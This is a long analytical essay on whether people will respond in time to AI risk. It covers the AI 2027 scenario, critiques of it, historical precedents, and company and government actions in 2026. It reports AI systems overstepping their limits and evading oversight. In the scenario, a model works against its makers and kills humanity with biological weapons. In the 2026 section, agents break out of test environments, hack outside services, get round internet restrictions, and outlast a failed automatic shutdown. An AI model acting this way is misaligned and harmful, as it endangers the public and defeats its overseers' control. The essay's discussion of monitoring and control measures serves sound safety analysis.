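In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people notice the danger but respond too late, in secret or by racing harder. In February 2027, the President rejects nationalising OpenBrain and orders tighter security instead, but Chinese spies steal its best model before the changes take effect. In July, rival companies ask for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but by then OpenBrain has the President's support. In August, American officials consider an arms-control treaty but prefer to extend their country's lead, so China's approaches to them produce no agreement.

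Outsiders know very little during these months. Britain's AI Security Institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain defines deployment as external release and keeps its best models in-house. The public first hears about the most dangerous model in October, when someone leaks a memo about signs that it is working against its makers. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, supported by China, India, Israel and Russia, demand a pause. The White House then forms a joint committee of government officials and OpenBrain managers. The committee has to decide whether to stop using the model, and the story has a different ending for each choice.

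The scenario includes a strong public reaction, but it comes too late. The public learns about the danger in October, and in the ending where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December. Events have already differed from the story in one respect. In the scenario, few people outside the company and the government know in early 2027 how much AI is accelerating research, but METR published its estimate for Anthropic in November 2026, although the company withheld most of the evidence.

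### What Buterin thinks the scenario leaves out

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has longer timelines than the AI 2027 scenario, but he sets that disagreement aside to focus on what happens after superintelligence arrives. His reply appears, with comments from several AI researchers, in Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences stay about as weak as they are now. The scenario has cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, so Buterin asks why it doesn't also have much better protection against disease.

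In the ending where everyone dies, the AI releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed through major cities in mid-2030, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin thinks existing ideas could make this much harder. He estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the transmission of a virus by a factor of 4, instant testing and quarantine by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. With these defences, they would infect about 0.8, so each outbreak would shrink. But Buterin's overall range is 10 to 20, and at the low end a measles patient would still infect 1.5 people. The factors are rough guesses, though even a partial defence might deter an AI from risking an attack.

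He is similarly optimistic about hacking. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would find many holes, but if software developers have one too, they can remove the bugs before releasing a program. He supports this with weak evidence, extrapolating a falling rate of bugs in carefully written code from figures gathered by an AI research tool. To counter AI persuasion, he proposes giving people AI assistants that are loyal to them and can spot manipulation. Since few people would have such assistants in time, he would start with politicians, officials and programmers.

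Buterin's defences work only if no single AI controls every country's police and physical security, can disable all their defences by hacking, or persuades people that they don't need to defend themselves. Most of the replies dispute those conditions rather than the technology.

Kokotajlo agreed that a well-prepared rival could defeat any particular attack, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. But he doubted there would be a rival with trustworthy AI. In the scenario, the leading companies' AIs are all disloyal, and they do the research. Abram Demski, another AI researcher, pointed out that such AIs could fail to invent a crucial defence or produce a poor version of it. Kokotajlo also thought that a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of each other, but making an AI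 trustworthy might delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions, was less worried about a six-month gap because he thought an AI would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover. He also suggested that the company could catch sabotage by asking both its AI and human experts for the fifty best ideas for defence, and investigating if the AI missed a very good one. Kokotajlo replied that company leaders who already trusted the AI would explain away the omission, much as the public tolerates AI companies that neglect obvious reforms.

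Some of this disagreement is about human behaviour more than about AI. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought that a rational and competent human response would cut the risk of AI takeover by significantly more than half, but he doubted that people would manage one. Yudkowsky shared that doubt, and asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions caused by chatbots before the delusions appeared. Someone who shares Schubert's view would expect people to do more than Finnveden or Yudkowsky expects, but would still need to explain who will build the defences and when they will start.

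### Four earlier dangers

Past dangers show which conditions help people respond in time. The year 2000 problem and the damage to the ozone layer are the usual examples of success. Climate policy and the early response to Covid-19 are much less encouraging.

| Danger | Length of warning | Visibility of the harm | Who bore the cost of acting | Cheap substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 problem | Decades for specialists, with an exact deadline | Little before 2000, but tests could reveal it | Mostly the organisations whose computers would fail | No, but programmers knew how to make the repairs |
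| Ozone loss | 13 years from the first major warning to a treaty | Clear once scientists found the Antarctic hole in 1985 | A small number of chemical companies and their customers | Yes, for most uses within a few years |
| Climate change | More than 40 years | Gradual, and for a long time hard to separate from normal weather | Nearly everyone who uses fossil fuels, often for the benefit of later generations | Not for most energy until the 2010s |
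| Covid-19 in early 2020 | About 12 weeks from the first reports to Britain's lockdown | Obvious in Wuhan and then Italy, but initially hidden elsewhere | Almost the whole population at once | No, and vaccines took most of a year |

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Programmers had published warnings since the 1970s, but most organisations waited until the second half of the 1990s to make repairs, which cost several hundred billion dollars worldwide. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries that had done far less to prepare, such as Italy and Russia. Defenders of the spending say those countries depended less on old custom-built software and received corrected programs from foreign suppliers. Both explanations are plausible, so the case is good evidence that people will act before a fixed deadline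 but weaker evidence that they prevented a catastrophe.

The ozone case is stronger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and tightened it later. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made free-riding less attractive. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had opposed regulation for years, but it could make money from the replacements. Even this success was slow. The treaty came after 13 years of argument, and in 2022 a UN-backed scientific assessment expected ozone to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

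The world had a longer warning about climate change than about ozone loss but responded much more weakly. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1990. The main difference is that fossil fuels powered most of the world's economy, while CFCs came from a few companies. Clean energy has spread much faster since the cost of solar electricity fell by about 90% after 2010. People did respond, but a long warning wasn't enough to make them respond quickly while clean energy was expensive.

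Covid-19 is the closest of the four to the AI scenarios because a delay of days mattered. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, and Britain locked down on 23 March. Infections that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week. Britain's public inquiry cited a modelling estimate that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave. But the eventual response was enormous. *Always Account for Adaptation* argues that the response shaped most people's experience of the period more than the disease did, and that early predictions had missed this. Vaccination began in December, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome.

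People acted in all four cases, which gives Schubert some support, but four cases are too few to show how often people fail to respond to danger. They acted in time when the people who had to pay also stood to gain, or when a replacement was available. AI has some of these advantages. Only a few companies build the most powerful models, and weaker AI can provide many of the benefits customers want. But weaker AI won't satisfy a government that wants to be ahead of its rivals. The worst harm also has not yet appeared, and experts disagree about whether it ever will.

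### When speed defeats the response

If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, institutions respond slowly, but not too slowly to be useful. A measure of ability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of about 1.6 in 12 weeks, the time Britain took to lock down in 2020. In *AI 2027*, however, the AIs of September 2027 make a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week. At that rate, a 12-week delay would allow up to 12 years' worth, although Kokotajlo and colleagues expect diminishing returns and physical limits to slow progress eventually.

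The speed of AI progress also affects whether rival developers can keep up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if all AIs grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if the growth rate keeps rising, the leader pulls away. Suppose an AI's power is proportional to 1 divided by the number of months left before its growth becomes explosive, and one company is six months ahead of another. When the leader has 12 months left and the follower has 18, the leader is 1.5 times as powerful. When the leader has one month left and the follower has seven, the leader is seven times as powerful, though its lead is still six months. A sudden breakthrough would be even worse because the first company to make it could use it to find the next ones before anyone else.

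AI would develop too fast for people to respond only if research kept accelerating despite shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks, the AI could turn its intelligence into power over the physical world before anyone stopped it, and the response started late. If the AI needs two years to build robots and factories, as Davidson's argument suggests, people have two more years to respond, provided they can tell that something is wrong. A government that had agreed beforehand to shut down certain data centres on a specific warning sign might need hours rather than months. Officials in *AI 2027* do set up an emergency shutdown system, but by September the evidence against the AI is too ambiguous to settle whether to stop using it.

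### Competition and complacency

People who are competing with each other can fail to respond even to a slow-moving danger. If one company pauses, another may overtake it, and a government may fear losing to a rival more than it fears its own AI. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and others think it's impossible to hold AGI back for very long because the incentives are too strong. Mowshowitz thought they might well be right. He put the chance that people would hold AGI back indefinitely above 1% but, assuming it isn't very hard to build, below 10%.

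The argument from competition works only if the competitors expect to gain from racing. Say a government values being first at 10 points, sharing the lead with its rival at 6, and a disaster at −100. If its rival has slowed down, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than about 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster. A government that believed racing added more risk than that would slow down out of self-interest. It might still race if it thought its rival was cheating, so both sides also need a way to check on each other.

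A temporary delay can also make a forecast wrong. A two-year delay, for example, would move superintelligence from 2027 to 2029. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a newer scenario from the *AI 2027* team, recommends a far longer delay. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China verify each other's compliance with a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The team presents this as what should happen, not as what it expects.

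Companies may also learn less from small failures than Schubert hopes. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* gives the example of a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler" after its owner released an untested update in 2025. The owner briefly took it down, and millions of people went on trusting its answers. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects companies to be careful by default, but it is weaker evidence about how people would react to an AI that had killed someone, because offensive messages are easy to ignore.

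The remaining worry is that expecting a response makes it less likely. Schubert warned that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves just as pessimistic ones can. Under the earlier formula, if a forecaster trusts people to deal with the danger and so announces a 10% chance of disaster, the real chance is 55%. The forecast defeats itself only if people take it as a reason to do less, and if those people would otherwise have done the work. A technician repairing a bank's computers in 1999 presumably kept going whatever the newspapers predicted, because it was his job. Fewer people have the job of dealing with the dangers of AI, and many of them work for the companies competing to build it.

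## What did companies and governments do in 2026 when warned?

AI companies held back training or releases several times in 2026, mostly after their models had broken into outside systems or produced worrying results in internal tests. Governments relied largely on voluntary agreements. There is no clear case of anyone slowing development because of a forecast alone. This gives some support to sleepwalk bias, since people did act, though more in response to visible failures than out of foresight.

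### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first big policy change of the year, Anthropic dropped a commitment it had made in 2023 to stop developing more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. The change came in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

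A reasonable argument for this condition is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest. It may also rarely be met, given how small a lead the AI Futures Project found when it graded its scenario.

### The pauses in training

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Smaller training runs soon resumed, but the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figures.

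OpenAI could have acted earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company saw signs of trouble but did not pause until outsiders had been hacked.

Anthropic found that its own models had also reached outside systems without permission. In a post on 31 August, it said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

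OpenAI's second pause began after another model got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. But an automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and restarted both on 1 October.

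By then OpenAI had blocked live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. On 23 October METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new weaknesses in the company's internal systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. OpenAI considers its protections good enough to continue but accepts that future models may find other gaps.

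### Holding back a model

Test results also changed what OpenAI released. In August it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. OpenAI responded by introducing isolated test environments and extra monitoring, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In September the company began releasing Astra but restricted its most powerful hacking abilities.

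OpenAI went further with the next version. In late September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still named it as a model the company was holding back. This is the year's best example of a company holding back a product before it had hurt anyone.

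Keeping a model from customers doesn't necessarily slow research, though. A company can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one.

OpenAI also began rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, in August (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It has introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases. It set these requirements itself and can change them, as Anthropic did with its own policy in February.

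### Outside evaluators

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in an essay to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic has started to keep its promise. It announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR was getting this access. Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The six can publish without prior approval, although Anthropic may redact material such as customer data and certain details of its models' design.

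METR's November report, from which Anthropic removed most of the key evidence, came from a separate project. Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that this work began well before the September pledge. The new arrangement should be judged by how much METR manages to publish under it.

Such work is also hard to fund. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It also conceded that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluators. Donations fund METR, but they probably can't support a large industry of evaluators.

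OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will make two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

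Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks this is far from what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

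Because evaluators can see only what was agreed in advance, they will struggle to find a problem that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do this, but he considers Altman's promise unmet. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments to the White House without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

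A dispute over firings at OpenAI may make employees less willing to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC article reposted as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this.

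### Washington and the states

In June, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before their release. On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a single page of promises, including internal controls, a team to check that those controls work, outside evaluation and board oversight.

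The accord seems to have no legal force. Trump followed it on 4 October with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the early announcements that gave the group a role in enforcing the accord. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that, after the group's first meeting, Clayton said it had set out "a protocol and path" for making sure the companies keep their promises. The group has 120 days to make recommendations, until about the start of February 2027.

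The accord has had at least one visible effect, since OpenAI cites it as a reason for giving evaluators access. Journalists and politicians can hold a company to a public promise even if no court can enforce it.

At least three US states have passed binding laws on the most advanced AI. California's took effect in January 2026, and Illinois's deals with audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. From 1 January 2027, it requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The New York law may make companies more careful, but it does more to inform the public about dangerous work than to limit the pace of that work.

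California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI in mid-November, calling the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court order or settlement could legally bind OpenAI, unlike its own promises. But lawsuits often take years, and Bonta's claims are still allegations.

Congress may become more active, though probably not quickly. Proposals include the AI Kill Switch Act, and Representative Yassamin Ansari wants lawmakers to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. The Congress elected in November first meets in January 2027, and bills still pending then will lapse. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, so supporters of a strict law may need enough votes to override a veto.

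### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September, the US government announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks on AI's risks and benefits. The Chinese government confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026) quotes both governments. Their statements match closely, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI".

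Such a channel could help Washington explain quickly and credibly if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, which Beijing might otherwise take for an attack. The two sides would have to agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Neither point was clear shortly before Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the newspaper that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

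At that meeting, the two leaders agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agreement afterwards, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement. An unwritten promise is hard to verify, and this one doesn't cover the development of more powerful AI.

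### Europe relaxes one set of rules and starts enforcing another

The EU delayed some of its AI rules in the same week that others became enforceable. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the use. On 2 August, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that OpenAI and Anthropic build. It can demand information, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

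The Commission's powers over general-purpose models matter more here than the postponement, which got much of the attention but has little to do with superintelligence. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. The Commission's powers are also the strongest legal powers over the leading AI companies that any measure above gives a government. But they apply to what companies offer in Europe, so a company could keep training a model that it never sells there.

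### What prompted each act

| Date | Act | Main trigger | Legally binding? | Did it slow development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Competition | No | No, it removed a possible brake |
| June | Trump orders voluntary checks before release | New models' hacking abilities | No, for companies | No clear effect |
| 27 July | EU postpones duties for high-risk uses | Concerns about cost and readiness | Yes | No, it relaxed the rules |
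| 2 August | Commission can enforce rules on general-purpose models | Timetable set in 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| July–August | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Breach of outside systems | No | Yes |
| August | OpenAI tightens controls on GPT-6 Astra | Its own tests, soon after the breach | No | Slightly |
| August | Anthropic pauses riskier training for several weeks | Breaches of outside systems | No | Yes, in part |
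| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training for 11 days | A model reached the internet | No | Yes |
| 25 September | US and China agree on an incident channel | Breaches and public warnings | No | No |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests | No | It delayed a release |
| 29 September | White House accord | Breaches and public warnings | No | No |
| 15 October | Anthropic gives METR employee-like access | Breaches and public warnings | No | No |
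| 16 November | OpenAI announces four outside evaluators | Breaches and public warnings | No | No |
| Mid-November | California sues OpenAI | Breaches of outside systems | Only if a court rules or the parties settle | Not yet |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Concern about future risks | Yes | Not yet in force |

Four of these fifteen acts followed directly from a model's unauthorised access to outside systems, and two followed a company's own tests. Another four came after both breaches and public warnings, and it is hard to tell which mattered more. None followed a superintelligence forecast alone. The three acts that clearly slowed training all came after a model had breached outside systems.

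The RAISE Act and the Commission's powers are partial exceptions to this pattern. Lawmakers wrote both before the breaches of 2026, with future dangers in mind. So governments can act in advance, but in these cases they did so through slow legislation that doesn't limit the pace of research.

It is too early to say how people will respond to the newest forecasts. METR's report on Anthropic came out only on 5 November. McCandlish promised new safety measures "in the coming weeks", and Ansari called for a pause later that month, but these are only statements so far.

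### Fast correction or brief delay?

An optimist can point out that the system corrected itself quickly and without a catastrophe. Within about five weeks of the July breach, OpenAI had paused some of its most important training and begun to rebuild its research systems. Anthropic had evaluators inside the company 33 days after promising them. By comparison, governments took 13 years to agree on the ozone treaty. The companies also gave up time and probably money when no law required it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition makes any slowdown impossible.

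This is evidence against the gloomiest predictions about human behaviour, but it is limited because the failures were survivable and fairly easy to notice. If each of the 80 incidents California alleges had a 1% chance of turning into a catastrophe, there would still be a 45% chance of getting through all of them safely. A good outcome in 2026 therefore can't show that learning from accidents is safe, especially if later models are better at causing harm or hiding it.

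A sceptic would say these steps were brief and voluntary, and that AI kept improving. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, although it delayed its largest run for longer. A company that had doubled its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic roughly has, could stop completely for 25 days and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 22 months. It would have to stop for half the year to return to its old pace. The AI Futures Project knew about both pauses when it forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and it still moved its dates earlier.

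Sceptics are right about the pace, but a pause can be useful without changing a forecast much. OpenAI used its pauses to cut training off from the internet and improve monitoring, which may prevent some future breaches even if superintelligence arrives no later. More seriously, almost all of this depends on the companies' continued goodwill. Anthropic's written promise to pause stood for more than two years, but the company dropped it five months before OpenAI had to stop training.

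## What does it mean to call AI a normal technology?

Brief pauses and voluntary promises look inadequate to anyone who expects superintelligence in 2027. They are less worrying if AI is a normal technology, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue it is in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses its title phrase to describe AI as a tool today, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and recommend that people treat it like other powerful general-purpose technologies. The prediction depends partly on the recommendation, because the paper expects AI to stay under control only if people work to control it. It doesn't expect this to require drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. The paper leaves military AI out of its analysis, which is a large omission because fear of a military rival is one of the main reasons a government might race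 to develop AI.

### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that AI affects society only at the end of a long process, and that something slows it down at every step. Narayanan used a four-step version of this process in slides for a World Bank conference.

| Step | Example from the slides | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent a method | Large language models | Hardware, cost, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
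| Companies turn it into products | An AI code editor | Products must work reliably, and much of the knowledge they need is unwritten |
| People start using the products | Individuals creating simple apps | Users have to learn new habits and find out what can go wrong |
| Organisations and laws adapt | Extreme personalisation | Firms must reorganise, and many people may have to agree on the changes |

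Electricity shows how slow the last step can be. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, the benefits barely showed in productivity statistics. Factory owners who installed electric power gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them.

Where mistakes are dangerous, AI can take just as long to come into use. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the company Epic, shows why caution makes sense. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether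 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a common treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already spotted.

They also expect limits on the invention of new methods. The number of AI papers has been doubling in less than two years, but researchers have often neglected unfashionable ideas, including neural networks for several decades. This is the least important part of their case, since they argue that the other three steps would keep social change slow even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

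### Why a capable AI may not be useful

Within hours, the game-playing program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, although their makers used a similar loop of practice and improvement. A chess program can learn from millions of lost games because losing does no harm, but a car can't learn by crashing that often.

An AI may be able to do each part of a job and still be too unreliable to do the whole job, which Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it will finish a 20-step task without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%, which is still poor for a task like booking travel and unacceptable for one like flying a plane.

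Some knowledge is also hard to get without real-world experience. Employees know things about how their company works that no one has written down, so developers may have to learn them separately in each industry or even each firm. An AI may need experiments on people to discover which drug or economic policy works, and society won't let companies run such experiments as fast as they like.

These problems are one reason test scores can mislead. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but the exam rewards memorised knowledge, which suits language models. Legal work such as preparing a filing also takes judgement, and reasonable lawyers can disagree about what a good filing looks like. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles professional work. They prefer studies that measure how much AI helps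 professionals in realistic conditions, and in early 2025 they thought these generally showed modest benefits.

That assessment has held up less well than the rest of the argument. METR now thinks AI caused most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress, which is more than a modest benefit, though Anthropic is an unusual employer. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't abandoned the assessment. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes a February 2026 paper on measuring the capability-reliability gap and a June 2026 essay titled *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*.

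### Intelligence and power

Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing an AI's thinking with a person's. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can place different species, let alone machines, on a single scale of intelligence. They also think the comparison measures the wrong thing, because AI's effects depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment.

People today have nearly the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, enough to alter the planet's climate. That power comes from knowledge, tools and large organisations such as governments. AI is another tool, so the fair comparison is between an AI and people using AI.

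In chess, a human working with an AI adds almost nothing, because the human can hardly do better than play whatever the machine suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like this, since most work depends less on fast calculation than chess does. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic system for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

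"AI as Normal Technology" makes two predictions that could prove its thesis wrong if they fail: AI will not do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. It suggests that good human performance at both tasks is already close to the limit, because chance decides much of the outcome.

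There is now some evidence against the prediction about persuasion. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly. But researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into seriously harming themselves, so the prediction will be difficult to test in the cases that matter most.

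### Control by ordinary means

Distinguishing intelligence from power leads to a different view of safety. People who worry about superintelligence generally assume that a sufficiently capable AI will become powerful whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making the AI's goals match its makers'. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in alignment as the main defence but think people can stop a capable AI from gaining dangerous power.

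They don't propose that a person should approve every action. That would remove most of the benefit of automation, and the person would probably end up approving everything without looking. Instead they borrow methods from engineering and computer security:

- audits before and during use
- monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong
- fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when it malfunctions
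- circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit
- "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its task

A hospital could apply several of these safeguards to an AI that orders drugs, without needing to know the AI's actual goals. The AI would have a daily spending limit and no access to patients' bank details or its own permissions. Staff could cancel an order within an hour, and the system would halt if orders suddenly jumped.

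Narayanan and Kapoor expect supervising AI to become a growing part of many jobs, much as factory work shifted from manual labour towards running machines. They think companies will mostly want good controls, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes, and that regulation should cover the cases where companies don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that takes over the world after being told to make as many paperclips as possible. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would fail long before anyone gave it control of something important. This argument works well for an AI that is merely too literal, but less well for one that behaves during tests and misbehaves later. They accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but regard it as an engineering problem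 that developers can address by inspecting a model's internal workings, using other AI to look for deception, and limiting the damage if they miss it.

### What "normal" does not mean

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to have profound effects, but many readers took the title *AI as Normal Technology* to mean that AI is unimportant or that nothing surprising will happen. The two corrected this reading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), where they suggest that *AI as Technology* would have been a better title if it had made clear what they were arguing against.

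A normal technology can still have unpredictable social effects. Few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, or that flattering chatbots would feed some users' delusions, while the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation did not arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor found the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* "eerily accurate" but thought it was mostly wrong about the social effects. Kokotajlo has conceded the second point. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments need to be able to adapt to surprises, and they base their policy proposals on this.

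Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rose after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users were disappointed. They found the new interest strange, because they expect AI's effects to be slow even if the technology keeps improving rapidly. How well a new model performs is therefore not evidence for or against their view.

In the guide, they also say that the core of their thesis is that a long chain of events separates a more capable AI from its effects on society, which gives people many chances to intervene. They call this a very weak claim that many readers find almost too obvious to state. It is weaker than the original essay's prediction that the effects will take decades, because someone could accept every step in the chain and still think AI will get through them all in five years. The prediction of decades depends on AI spreading about as slowly as electricity and computers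 did.

The label itself still attracts criticism. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) treats calling AI "normal" as a rhetorical choice. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing that wish. Even if that is so, it has no bearing on whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

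### Six objections

Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published the most detailed rebuttal, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in 2025. They dispute six claims they find in the essay:

1. Advanced AI will spread slowly.
2. There are strict speed limits on AI progress.
3. Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.
4. Controlling AI is enough, even without alignment.
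5. Policymakers can give "speculative" risks low priority.
6. There is no need to prepare for risks that are far away.

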